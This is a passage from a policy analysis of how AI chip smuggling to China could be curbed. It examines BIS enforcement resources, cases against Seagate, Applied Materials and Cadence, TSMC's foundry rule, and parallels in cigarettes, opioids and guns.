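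The person handling a sale may have a stronger incentive to approve it than the company does. The commission arrives soon after the order ships, while most smuggling investigations take years, according to Gerut. The company's shareholders pay any fine.

When chips are scarce, refusing a sale costs a server maker less than this example suggests, because it can sell the same machines to someone else. But a smuggler may be willing to pay more than an honest buyer. Greg Thomas, whose firm ChainSentry monitors unofficial chip sales, told Gerut that "the money is just too good".

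Small resellers are harder to deter than server makers. One customer can provide most of a reseller's income, and the reseller's owner can close the business when investigators arrive. A company the size of Dell would risk its whole future supply of Nvidia chips by diverting them. The supplier therefore has another reason to check a reseller's customers itself.

### BIS's money and staff

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has grown quickly from a small base. Its under secretary gave Congress the latest enforcement figures in July (Kessler, 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). The earlier figures come from its head of enforcement (Peters, 2026, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*) and from the bureau's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025). *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026) gives the newer totals for the whole bureau.

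| | Earlier figure | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole bureau's budget | $191 million (fiscal 2024) | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $87 million (fiscal 2025) | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 247 (fiscal 2024) | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 12 (June 2025) | 25 | 65 |

BIS's 2027 budget request would pay for 290 more agents in the United States, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. Congress decides how much of the request to fund.

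Kessler told lawmakers that enforcement resources were "spread too thin". Servers worth more than four times the 2026 enforcement budget left through the alleged Supermicro scheme in about three weeks. BIS field agents averaged 23 or 26 cases each in 2025 (the budget request gives both figures), compared with 6 to 10 for FBI and Homeland Security agents doing similar work.

The officials abroad matter most for diversion, because they make most of the visits to buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* lists 11 officers and an analyst in Ottawa:

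| Post | Officers | Countries listed under the post |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 2 | China, South Korea |
| Hong Kong | 1 | Hong Kong, Japan, Taiwan |
| Taipei | 1 | None separately |
| Singapore | 1 | Singapore, Malaysia, Australia |
| New Delhi | 1 | India, Pakistan |
| Dubai | 1 | United Arab Emirates, Israel, Malta |
| Istanbul | 1 | Turkey |
| Frankfurt | 2 | European Union, Switzerland |
| Helsinki | 1 | None separately |

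Kessler's figure of 25 probably includes newer posts and may include staff who are not export control officers. Still, on this list a single officer in Singapore covers Singapore and Malaysia, where many of the alleged smuggling routes run. Thailand is not listed under any post, though the officers work across regions and may travel there.

### Too few visits, or the wrong ones?

An end-use check is a visit or inquiry to confirm who a buyer is or whether exported goods are where they should be. The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 of them in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, up from about 1,440 the year before, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Export control officers carried out about 88% of these checks. The dozen officers averaged about 135 checks each, or one every two working days, on top of their other duties. The total covers every kind of controlled good, from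 machine tools to chemicals.

BIS carried out only 54 of the checks before deciding on a licence. It processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025, or roughly 560 for every advance check. The other 1,786 checks came after shipment, when a smuggler may already have moved the goods.

These numbers are small, but knowing which buyers to visit may matter more than making more visits. If each order were for 2,000 chips, Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling would come to about 115 orders a year. BIS could have visited all of those buyers with about 6% of its 2025 checks if it had known who they were. Server makers know who placed the large orders, and they could give BIS the serial numbers an officer should find on site.

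BIS has so far depended on companies to volunteer much of this. In its budget request, the bureau says enforcement depends "especially" on help from American industry and academia. A 2024 Senate inquiry criticised the bureau for relying on chipmakers' voluntary compliance, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senate finds Commerce Department's efforts to enact bans and sanction inadequate*. The November 2026 licence rule should give BIS the buyers' names for many large orders, but it also gives its licensing staff more applications to read.

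### Powers that companies do not have

BIS can subpoena documents and, with a warrant, search premises. These powers let investigators follow a payment through several banks or compare what two competing server makers sold to the same customer. Nvidia can ask for the same records, but the customer can refuse. The government's intelligence agencies may also hear about a Chinese buyer that isn't named on any invoice.

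US officials can also check export declarations. US law keeps these confidential, so Nvidia can't look up what a server maker's customer shipped abroad, although it can buy some other countries' trade records. Officials can hold goods at the border too. In fiscal 2025, BIS detained 705 shipments of all kinds and made 232 seizures.

A customs officer still needs a reason to open a box. Hao Global shipped chips labelled as "adapter modules", according to Dennis. A declaration like that would not attract much attention unless someone had warned the officer about the sender.

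Trackers help once investigators suspect a shipment. Reuters reported in 2025 that US authorities had hidden them in selected consignments of Dell and Supermicro servers. According to Tom's Hardware, some were in the packaging and others inside the servers, and the larger ones were about the size of a smartphone. Officials usually need a court order to place a tracker, but export enforcement agents can sometimes place one with only administrative approval. Unlike a seller's questionnaire, a tracker can show where a server goes after its paperwork is no longer accurate. Smugglers know about the practice, however. In one case a suspect allegedly told accomplices to "pay attention to see if there is a tracker on it".

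Blacklisting has the widest effect. An Entity List entry binds every supplier of goods under US export rules, including suppliers unaware of any suspicion about the buyer. Nvidia can refuse to sell to a customer, but it cannot stop AMD from selling to that customer. Buyers who avoid inspection can also be listed. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) listed an Indian company, AR Sales, for diverting goods to Russia and for evasive behaviour that had prevented end-use checks or made them inaccurate.

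A blacklist's weakness is that it is slow to update. BIS took 17 months after its agents' visit to list Megaspeed, while a smuggler can set up a new shell company in days.

### Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand

Once servers are in Southeast Asia, American officers have no power to search warehouses or stop lorries. The local authorities do, but their laws cover different things.

Malaysia has the most specific rule. The Chaudfontaine Newsletter (2025), a bulletin on trade controls, lists a directive on AI chips from Malaysia's trade ministry dated 14 July 2025. The directive requires a permit to export high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia or send them through the country, and traders must notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead. It came about two months after the $510 million of servers in the Supermicro case had allegedly moved. The mislabelled shipment that Malaysia has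 since intercepted, worth $12.2 million, would be about 40 servers at $300,000 each.

Singapore's government told parliament in February 2025 that it enforces export controls agreed by groups of countries, but has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral controls. This helps explain why its prosecutors relied on a fraud charge that month. Singapore's customs and police can also investigate false declarations, as they did with Megaspeed.

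Thailand's main law on the subject, from 2019, controls goods that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. It would probably not cover a server whose paperwork says it is for an ordinary commercial data centre. Several of the alleged schemes used Thai buyers or routes, but neither Thai nor Malaysian prosecutors brought any of the eight criminal cases.

The United States is trying to close these gaps through trade deals. BIS's annual report describes agreements that require several countries to align with American export controls and coordinate enforcement. A government that signs one may still assign few customs officers to enforcement, particularly if it wants data-centre investment and the smuggled chips do it no harm.

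### When officials approve the wrong buyer

In early November 2026 the *New York Times* investigated New Matrix, a Chinese company that the Commerce Department had cleared to build H200s into servers. The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), which republished the investigation, describes the company's listed Beijing address as an empty shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. New Matrix was not in the building's directory, and the property managers had no record of it.

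New Matrix was only 17 months old. Chinese corporate records linked its owners to a private equity fund that the US government had blacklisted in 2024. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) identifies the fund as Wise Road Capital. Two analysts who examined the records thought New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with the fund. The problem may extend beyond New Matrix, since Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reports similar doubts about a second company.

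An empty office in November doesn't prove that New Matrix would have diverted anything, and the company may work from another address. But BIS's own advice tells sellers to find out when a new customer was incorporated, who owns it and whether its site can run the machines. An official who followed that advice would have had questions for New Matrix. The government had also cleared New Matrix to act as a server maker, and server makers learn where the finished machines go.

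Nvidia's checks may have failed here too. Lenovo says it can sell H200s in China "as part of Nvidia's export license", according to Quartz (2026). If New Matrix's approval came under a similar licence, Nvidia would have had to describe the recipient's customer checks and physical security to BIS.

Haste may explain the government's failure. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, though this does not show that anyone rushed New Matrix's review. BIS did handle a large volume, approving licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records mark those chips as approved but not shipped.

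Auditors have also found weaknesses in BIS's checks after shipment. In June 2026 the Commerce Department's inspector general reported that BIS was not effectively monitoring certain checks on exports to China and Hong Kong, according to Salehi's *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (2026). A month earlier, the inspector general's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) concluded that BIS needed to strengthen its end-use checks to stop restricted shipments to Russia and Belarus. More officers would help with both problems, but BIS would also have to follow up on what the officers find.

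### Who has the information, and who has the power

Some of the work requires a government, while a seller could do much of the rest by asking questions and turning down orders:

| Task | Who has the information | What it takes to act |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that a site exists and can power the servers | Buyer, installer, server maker | A seller willing to refuse the order |
| Match a found chip to its first buyers | Nvidia and the server maker | Cooperation, or a subpoena |
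| Trace money past the immediate buyer | Banks | A subpoena |
| Uncover a hidden Chinese owner | Company registries, sometimes intelligence agencies | Research; state power if the records are false |
| Open a crate in transit | Often nobody, without a tip | The local customs authority |
| Cut a buyer off from all American suppliers | BIS and other agencies | The Entity List |

Companies and officials often fail to combine what they know. A company that drops a suspicious customer does not have to tell BIS, and BIS investigators were reluctant to discuss the Megaspeed case with Nvidia. BIS can act on a suspicion without publishing it by telling a company in a private letter that sales to a named buyer need a licence. If BIS had sent such letters to Nvidia and the American server makers in June 2025, when agents visited Megaspeed, it might have stopped the 17,544 GB300s that reached Megaspeed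 in November. But the letters would also have revealed the suspicion to several companies, and a leak could have given Megaspeed time to move its chips.

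## What happened when other manufacturers were made responsible

BIS and the Justice Department have punished several large technology companies for goods that reached restricted buyers. In most of these cases the company knew who its customer was, so they are weak evidence about a maker whose products are diverted two or three sales later. Closer comparisons are chip foundries, makers of the ordinary chips found in Russian missiles, and manufacturers of cigarettes, opioids and guns.

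### Export penalties

Seagate, which makes hard disk drives, agreed in April 2023 to pay $300 million for selling drives to Huawei. It was the largest standalone administrative penalty in BIS's history. In August 2020 BIS had extended its controls on Huawei to foreign-made goods produced with certain American technology. The only two other companies able to make the drives stopped selling to Huawei and said so publicly. Seagate announced that it would continue, and became Huawei's sole supplier of the drives. BIS (2023) counted more than 7.4 million drives, worth $1.1 billion, that Seagate sold directly to Huawei over about 13 months. Seagate also gave Huawei more than $1 billion in credit. The dispute was only over whether the sales were legal, and Seagate said when it settled that it had believed they were.

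BIS estimated that the penalty was more than twice Seagate's net profit on the sales. A penalty of that size makes such sales unprofitable on average if the chance of being penalized is one in two, but perhaps not if it is one in ten. The penalty was only 27% of the value of the drives, although BIS can charge up to 200%.

Applied Materials, a maker of chip-manufacturing machines, did pay the full 200%. On 25 September 2020 BIS told it in writing that it needed a licence to supply SMIC, China's leading foundry. The next day a managing director told staff to go into "hyper drive" on a plan to finish the machines in South Korea. Applied Materials shipped partly built equipment from Massachusetts to its Korean subsidiary, which did some further assembly and testing and then sent it to SMIC. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) lists 54 such shipments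 and two attempted ones, together worth $126 million.

The company's trade-compliance group had concluded that enough work in Korea would make the equipment foreign, a test that comes from customs law and appears nowhere in the EAR. Staff had set up an automatic block on shipments to SMIC but overrode it by hand whenever an order met their checklist. BIS accepted that the company had misunderstood the rules but still imposed the maximum penalty the statute allows. According to the order, the company also feared that foreign competitors would take at least $112 million a year of its sales, which may explain why nobody examined a convenient legal theory more closely.

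Cadence, which sells chip-design software and hardware, is the clearest example of a firm whose employees knew a buyer was restricted. In July 2025 it agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, the company's Chinese subsidiary sold to a military university under an alias, and employees installed equipment on the campus. Cadence's export control officer had emailed staff about the university's blacklisting the day it happened. Three months later, the head of sales in China told colleagues to use only the alias when writing in English. Employees hid the connection from compliance staff, and some of them earned commissions on the sales.

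Supermicro's penalty over Iran was much smaller and came two decades earlier, but the case involved an outside distributor. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company sent servers and parts to Iran through a distributor in Dubai six times between 2001 and 2003. According to officials, one of its senior sales executives knew or had reason to know that such exports were banned. Supermicro pleaded guilty in 2006 and paid three agencies a total of about $455,000.

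| Company | How the goods reached the restricted buyer | What the company knew | Penalty | Penalty as a share of the goods' value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate (2023) | Direct sales to Huawei | The buyer's identity | $300 million | 27% |
| Cadence (2025) | Its own Chinese subsidiary | Sales staff knew who was behind the alias | Over $140 million | About 300%, including forfeiture |
| Applied Materials (2026) | Its own Korean subsidiary | The buyer's identity; it misread the rules | $252.5 million | 200% |
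| Supermicro (2006) | A distributor in Dubai | A sales director knew or had reason to know of the embargo | About $455,000 | Not public |
| TSMC (under investigation) | A Chinese design company | TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020 | None announced by August 2026 | Up to 200% |

The size of these penalties is only loosely related to blame. Applied Materials paid a far higher rate for a mistake about the law than Seagate did for sales that its competitors had refused to make. Policy had changed between the two cases, and in March 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised a "dramatic increase" in fines. Applied Materials' $252.5 million penalty was still about 1% of its fiscal 2022 revenue.

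It is hard to tell whether the fines deterred anyone. Most of the violations ended before the big penalties began, so the companies could not have learned from those penalties. Bosch is a partial exception. Morales (2026), in *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*, reports that the German company sold controlled goods and software to Huawei between 2020 and 2024. If so, some of those sales came after Seagate's penalty for sales to the same customer, though Bosch may not have realised that the rules covered its products.

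Supermicro's history is also discouraging. It set up an export control programme before the government formally charged it, and the sentencing memo called its fines "sufficient to deter other companies from committing similar crimes". Prosecutors have since accused one of its co-founders of running the largest known diversion of Nvidia chips. One company's record proves little about deterrence in general, but it suggests that a compliance programme designed to prevent ordinary violations may not stop a senior insider.

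### TSMC and the chips that reached Huawei

Nvidia's position is more like TSMC's than Seagate's. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a TSMC chip inside. The chip matched a design TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese company, according to Claims Journal (2025). Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million chips of that design and that most had probably gone to Huawei. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020 and was cooperating with an investigation.

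Nobody has publicly accused TSMC of knowing where the chips were going. Heim argues that, given the risk of diversion, the fact that the design was for AI should have been enough to stop TSMC from making it for a company based in China. A foundry can examine the design it is asked to make, whereas Nvidia can't tell by examining an H200 whether it belongs to a smuggler or a bank.

TSMC could be fined $1 billion, twice the roughly $500 million that Sophgo's orders were worth. In August 2026, almost two years after the discovery, John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China (2026), still called it only a potential penalty. TSMC had already changed its behaviour by then. It suspended shipments to Sophgo soon after TechInsights' finding and cut ties with other firms over similar concerns. The threat of a fine may have been enough to prompt these changes, but Commerce had also ordered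 TSMC in November 2024 to stop sending China its most advanced chips for AI use.

### A presumption against the foundry's customer

In January 2025 BIS removed much of this guesswork by requiring foundries to presume that any advanced logic chip they make on a 16-nanometre or finer process is a restricted AI chip, and so needs an export licence, unless there is evidence to the contrary. Before that, as Moolenaar wrote in his letter, a front company could simply lie to the foundry about a chip's specifications and final user.

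BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) summarises the three main ways the presumption could originally be overcome. The first was for BIS to have approved the chip's designer. The second was for the designer to have "authorised" status, which covers some companies that meet set criteria, including while BIS considers their applications. The third was for a packaging company approved by BIS to vouch for the chip. Packaging turns a bare piece of silicon into a finished component, and whoever does it can estimate the number of transistors. A chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors could escape the presumption, whereas an H100 has 80 billion.

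The rule moves part of the burden to the government, because BIS has to vet the designers. In April 2026 BIS postponed the application deadline by eight months, to 31 December, partly to give itself more time to process applications.

It was also unclear for more than a year whether all of the foundry rule was in force. The Biden administration had announced it days before leaving office, together with the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader plan for licensing chips worldwide, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*. The foundry rule relied on a worldwide licence requirement that first appeared in the Diffusion Rule. When BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, a foundry could argue that the licence requirement no longer applied.

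In August 2026, Moolenaar asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) either to publish guidance stating that the requirement still applied or to formally rescind the Diffusion Rule and write a separate requirement for foundries. As far as he knew, foundries were still complying, but he warned that another failure like the one with Sophgo would become much more likely if they decided the requirement no longer applied to them. In November, BIS rescinded the Diffusion Rule but kept the foundry presumption and reduced the ways designers in countries that need licences for AI chips could overcome it.

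TSMC responded almost at once. By 20 November it had told staff to halt affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer had a licence, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, The Straits Times, 2026). Affected customers can generally still order chips made on the older 28- and 40-nanometre processes. TSMC also told staff to look more closely at customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through subsidiaries abroad.

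This is good evidence that a duty on a manufacturer can work quickly when the manufacturer knows what it must check, though it doesn't yet show how many chips Huawei has lost. A source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November, but those orders may have been lawful under the earlier version of the rule. The presumption also stops honest companies whose chips are below the performance limits, a drawback that BIS evidently decided to accept.

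The comparison with Nvidia holds best for the burden of proof. An order from a new cloud company in Southeast Asia could likewise be treated as suspect until someone shows who owns the company and where the servers will run. But a foundry can overcome the presumption by measuring the chip, whereas measuring an H200 doesn't show who will use it. A customer that TSMC rejects also has few other places to get advanced chips made, while a broker rejected by one maker of Nvidia servers can try another.

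### Ordinary chips in Russian weapons

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies banned most chip sales to the Russian military and its suppliers, but Western chips have continued to turn up in Russian weapons. Ukraine's anti-corruption agency found 2,797 foreign components in these weapons, 72% of American origin, according to Gerut.

The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined four of the manufacturers (AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments) and published its report in September 2024. None of the four was accused of selling to the Russian military, and the chips had passed through distributors and then through resellers in places such as Hong Kong and Turkey. The subcommittee's staff criticised weaknesses in how the companies audited distributors and traced recovered chips, and wanted them to look for diversion instead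 of waiting for others to report it. The companies replied that they had stopped selling to Russia in 2022 and could not control every later resale of a common part.

The wider campaign had disappointing results. Russia imported $8.8 billion of goods it needed for military production in the first ten months of 2023. Researchers at the Kyiv School of Economics estimated that this was only about 10% below the level before the full-scale sanctions. The value overstates what Russia received, because smugglers charged more, and it includes goods that no Western company made. A component in a missile may also have left its factory long before 2022. So these figures can't show how much better or worse the four companies' own checks performed.

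Injured Ukrainians and relatives of the dead sued Texas Instruments, AMD, Intel and the distributor Mouser Electronics in Texas, arguing that the companies breached a duty under state law by letting components fall into the wrong hands. The companies asked the court to dismiss the case, saying they did not make the sales in question. Mouser denied the allegations and said it was committed to complying with export controls. In May 2026 a judge was about to hear arguments on the motion to dismiss. If the case goes ahead, the plaintiffs could obtain internal records of what the companies knew about particular distributors, which would matter to other chipmakers whatever the verdict.

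A similar suit over AI chips would be much harder to bring. Victims of a missile strike can point to part numbers on the fragments, but someone harmed by a Chinese military AI system could rarely show that a diverted Nvidia chip had trained it.

In other respects Nvidia has the easier job. The industry sells nearly a trillion chips a year, and most are cheap parts used in cars and washing machines as well as drones. Nobody can investigate the buyer of a two-dollar microcontroller. An eight-chip AI server costs about $300,000, so checking its buyer would add little to the cost. The Russian experience is stronger evidence that distributors let chips reach restricted buyers than that a maker of expensive equipment can't prevent it.

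### Cigarettes: paying for what customs seized

Philip Morris International accepted a more direct form of responsibility. In the 1990s smugglers brought large numbers of genuine Western cigarettes into the European Union untaxed. The European Community and several member states sued in New York, accusing tobacco companies of supplying the smugglers. In July 2004 Philip Morris settled its part of the dispute without admitting liability. It agreed to pay about $1.25 billion over 12 years and to change how it sold cigarettes.

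Philip Morris had to vet its distributors, keep sales to each market in line with real demand there, and mark its packaging so that officials could trace seized cigarettes to the first buyer. It also had to pay when customs seized large amounts of its genuine cigarettes, even without proof that it knew about the smugglers. It owed the full unpaid taxes on any single seizure of 50,000 or more cigarettes, and five times the taxes on seized cigarettes beyond 90 million in a year.

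A shipping container holds about ten million cigarettes. If the tax due on each was 15 cents, a single seized container would cost the company €1.5 million, or €7.5 million at the higher rate.

The European Commission reported in its 2016 assessment of the EU's agreement with Philip Morris that seizures of the company's genuine cigarettes fell by about 85% between 2006 and 2014. It also found no similar reduction in illicit cigarettes overall. Smugglers had moved to "cheap whites", brands that small factories make legally in one country mainly for smuggling into another. The EU let the agreement expire in July 2016.

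Better policing could explain part of the 85%, but it should have reduced other smuggled brands too. The gap between the two trends suggests that Philip Morris gained control over its own supply. This evidence calls for some caution, though, because Philip Morris helped decide which seized cigarettes were genuine, and it owed nothing for counterfeits. In a 2016 assessment of the EU's tobacco agreements in *Tobacco Control*, Luk Joossens, Anna Gilmore and colleagues calculated that seizure payments amounted to a small fraction of 1% of the revenue that governments lost to illicit cigarettes, which they considered too little to deter anyone. If they are right, the annual payments, the lawsuits and the risk of more lawsuits probably had more effect than the seizure payments.

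Switching to other brands would be a smaller problem with AI chips than with cigarettes. A smoker can change brands in a day, and small factories can make a passable cigarette. A Chinese AI company that loses its supply of smuggled Nvidia chips can buy from Huawei, but Chinese manufacturers can't make enough advanced chips to meet demand. The company could also buy smuggled AMD chips, which is an argument for putting the same duty on every American chip designer.

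The seizure payments themselves would work badly for AI chips. They worked for cigarettes because customs officers across the EU wanted to stop the smuggling and told the manufacturer what they had found. Most diverted AI chips end up in China, where their resale is legal and the authorities have no reason to report serial numbers to Washington. Nvidia would pay only for the few shipments intercepted on the way, and it might pay more if it helped officials intercept them.

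### Opioids: the distributor's customer

Mallinckrodt, one of the largest American makers of the painkiller oxycodone, sold most of its pills to distributors, which sold them to pharmacies. Some of those pharmacies served "pill mills", clinics that prescribed opioids to almost anyone who paid. *The Washington Post* reported in 2017 that 500 million of the company's pills had gone to Florida between 2008 and 2012. According to the newspaper, prosecutors summarised the company's defence as a claim that everyone knew what was happening in Florida but Mallinckrodt had no duty to report it.

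American drug law is stricter than export law about suspicious orders. Every registered manufacturer and distributor must operate a system to detect such orders and must report them to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). An order may be suspicious because of its size, frequency or departure from the usual pattern. But the opioid manufacturer Mallinckrodt sold directly to established distributors, and it was disputed whether its duty extended to the pharmacies they supplied.

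The company could see those pharmacies because of how it paid discounts. A distributor bought pills at the list price and sold them to a pharmacy at a lower price the pharmacy had negotiated with Mallinckrodt. The distributor then claimed the difference from Mallinckrodt, which is known as a chargeback. To get the money, it had to report which pharmacy had bought the pills and how many. Mallinckrodt had therefore built up a detailed record of its customers' customers for purely commercial reasons.

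In July 2017 the drug manufacturer Mallinckrodt agreed to pay $35 million to settle the US government's claims over suspicious orders and poor record-keeping, without admitting liability. It also agreed to analyse its chargeback data and report to the DEA any suspicious purchases further down the supply chain. The Justice Department called the settlement the first of its size with a manufacturer over suspicious orders.

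The settlement is hard to credit with any measurable reduction in diversion. Oxycodone deaths in Florida fell by about half between 2010 and 2012, long before Mallinckrodt signed it. The state had cracked down on pill mills, the DEA had raided clinics, and another manufacturer had made its best-known opioid harder to crush. Opioid prescriptions nationwide had also been falling since 2012. Deaths from all opioids nevertheless rose from about 48,000 in 2017 to about 80,000 in 2021, mostly because of illicit fentanyl, which pharmacy orders would not have revealed. The case does show that a manufacturer can learn who buys from its distributor if money depends on the distributor's report.

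Nvidia also depends on its partners to report their customers, as it did when it miscounted Megaspeed's chips. If a partner had to name the end user to collect a rebate on each chip, it would lose a large sum in rebates by leaving out a large customer. A dishonest partner would still give a false name, and an honest one might unknowingly pass on a false name from its customer.

The comparison is weaker for judging orders. Every pharmacy has a DEA registration, a fixed address and years of regular purchases, so an analyst can see that a town of 3,000 people does not need a million pills. A data-centre company may be a year old and only ever place two orders. The nearest equivalent to the town's population is the site's electricity supply. Checking it would have exposed some of the largest suspicious purchases of AI servers, but not an order for 20 machines.

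### Guns: when supplying a careless dealer counts as helping

In *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the US Supreme Court considered whether a manufacturer aids a crime by continuing to supply dealers who sell to criminals. Mexico had sued seven American gunmakers and a distributor, alleging that they knew some dealers regularly sold guns to traffickers, kept supplying those dealers through wholesalers, and refused to impose controls such as a ban on bulk sales. A 2005 federal law protects gunmakers from most lawsuits over crimes that others commit with their products, unless the maker caused the harm by knowingly breaking a law on gun sales. Mexico argued that the makers had done so by aiding and abetting the dealers' illegal sales.

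The court rejected the claim unanimously in June 2025. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that aiding a crime requires taking part in it and wanting it to succeed. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the makers had helped with, and most of the makers sold to wholesalers rather than dealers. A company did not aid a crime merely by failing to police independent businesses further down the supply chain, even if it knew some of them would break the law.

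Kagan contrasted the case with *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which a drug company had sold a single doctor far more morphine than any practice could use and encouraged the purchases with bulk discounts. The court upheld the conspiracy conviction because the company knew about a particular buyer and actively promoted the illegal business.

On this reasoning, Nvidia does not aid smuggling merely by selling to server makers while knowing that some of their machines end up in China. It would be at greater legal risk if it knew that a particular cloud company was diverting servers and gave that company priority on its next order. But the case does not settle what BIS can do. BIS claims it can impose civil penalties for causing or aiding an export violation without proving knowledge, and the D.C. Circuit declined to overturn that position in the FedEx case. Nvidia could also face a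 negligence suit, because the law that Mexico tried to get around by alleging aiding and abetting protects only the gun industry.

American law has mostly shielded gunmakers, so there is little evidence of how they would respond to liability, but there is some evidence about dealers. The federal firearms agency reported in 2000 that about 1% of dealers accounted for more than half of the crime guns it had traced to active dealers, though some of those dealers simply sold more guns. In 1999, a Milwaukee-area shop that led the country in traced crime guns stopped selling cheap handguns after bad publicity. Daniel Webster and colleagues at Johns Hopkins found that the number of newly sold guns turning up in crimes in Milwaukee then fell by 44%. Such a large drop after a change at one shop suggests that buyers don't always go elsewhere, but the finding comes from a single city, and changes in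 policing or demand could account for part of the drop.

Known AI chip diversion is similarly concentrated, with two cases accounting for more than four-fifths of the chips on Epoch AI's list. A manufacturer might therefore prevent much of it by refusing to supply a few suspicious buyers. But researchers identified the worst gun dealers from serial numbers that police traced after crimes, and there is no comparable supply of chips recovered from China.

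In March 2000, Smith & Wesson agreed with the Clinton administration to sell only through dealers who followed a code of conduct, in return for relief from some lawsuits. No other major gunmaker joined the agreement. Gun owners organised a boycott, sales dropped, and in 2001 the company's British owner sold it for $15 million plus debt, after paying more than $112 million for it in 1987. The wider gun market was weak at the time, so the boycott may not explain the whole loss. Nvidia's customers could also object to stricter checks, but they would find it harder to leave because no competitor could replace most of Nvidia's chips at short notice.

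## Proposals to make the chipmaker check more or pay more

Congress may soon require checks on AI chips after they go abroad. On 3 December 2026, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang, Senator Tim Scott agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and only Scott's approval was still needed. The House had passed its own version on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). In early December both chambers still had to vote on the final text before the president could sign it. Lawmakers like to attach other measures to the defence bill because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century.

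Of the three bills, the Chip Security Act deals most directly with sellers' duties. Senator Jim Banks's AI Overwatch Act mostly governs which chips companies may sell to China, though it also contains language backed by Senator Dave McCormick on Chinese companies that rent chips in foreign data centres. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines. Banks was presumably referring to it when he said that Senator Pete Ricketts also had legislation "baked into that bill", as quoted in IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

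### A duty to identify the end user

Sellers now usually have to ask who will use a chip only when something about the order looks suspicious. A statutory know-your-customer duty would require them to ask for every order, and failing to ask would itself be a violation. Banks and Elizabeth Warren came close to proposing this in March 2026, when they asked Commerce to demand auditable commitments from end users in Southeast Asia.

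The duty would be awkward to apply to Nvidia's own sales, because it often sells a chip to a server maker before anyone has ordered the finished server. The duty would therefore have to apply when the server maker sells the server. Before shipping, the server maker could send Nvidia the buyer's name, owners and installation address, and Nvidia could have ten working days to object. BIS would audit a sample of these files. A dishonest executive at the server maker could still falsify a file, but would also have to deceive Nvidia's staff, who do not work for him.

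If the direct cost of a site visit is $20,000, the visit adds less than 0.1% to the hypothetical $30 million order for 100 servers, but almost 7% to the price of one $300,000 server. A sensible law would therefore exempt small orders, but smugglers could respond by splitting a large order among shell companies. Adding up each year's purchases by site, owner and source of payment would make that harder, though it would not help if the owners were well hidden.

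BIS has already tried a version of the duty to identify the user in its January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that Nvidia "must live with" the detailed terms, according to Khawam. But critics point out that some of the most likely buyers have documented ties to China's military, and the Defense Department lists Tencent as a Chinese military company. Nvidia could easily identify Tencent but would have much more trouble finding out what Tencent does with the chips. The duty therefore works better against shell companies than against well-known buyers with several kinds of customer.

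### A registry of chips and owners

The Chip Security Act could also lead to a government registry of chips. On 28 June 2026 Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered a version of the act as an amendment to the House defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would allow, but not require, the commerce secretary to keep a record of each covered chip, including its location and current end user. To fill in that record, the secretary could demand information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or exporting the chip. The final defence bill could use different wording.

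A registry of this kind would not be technically difficult, since Nvidia's chips number in the millions and American states register more than 250 million vehicles. The hard part would be keeping the entries accurate. If Nvidia separately reported the same serial numbers, a server maker would have a strong incentive to register a sale correctly, because a mismatch would show up at once. But a data-centre owner who sold servers to a buyer in Shenzhen would want to leave the entry unchanged.

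This makes a registry better at catching bad counts than at catching lies. Nvidia gave officials a count of Megaspeed's chips that was 50,000 too low. If every server maker had registered its deliveries, BIS could have produced its own count and asked Megaspeed to account for the difference. In the Supermicro case, the registry would have listed the Southeast Asian pass-through company as the owner of thousands of servers. The replicas' copied serial numbers might have matched those entries, so an inspector would have needed to switch the machines on to tell that they were fake.

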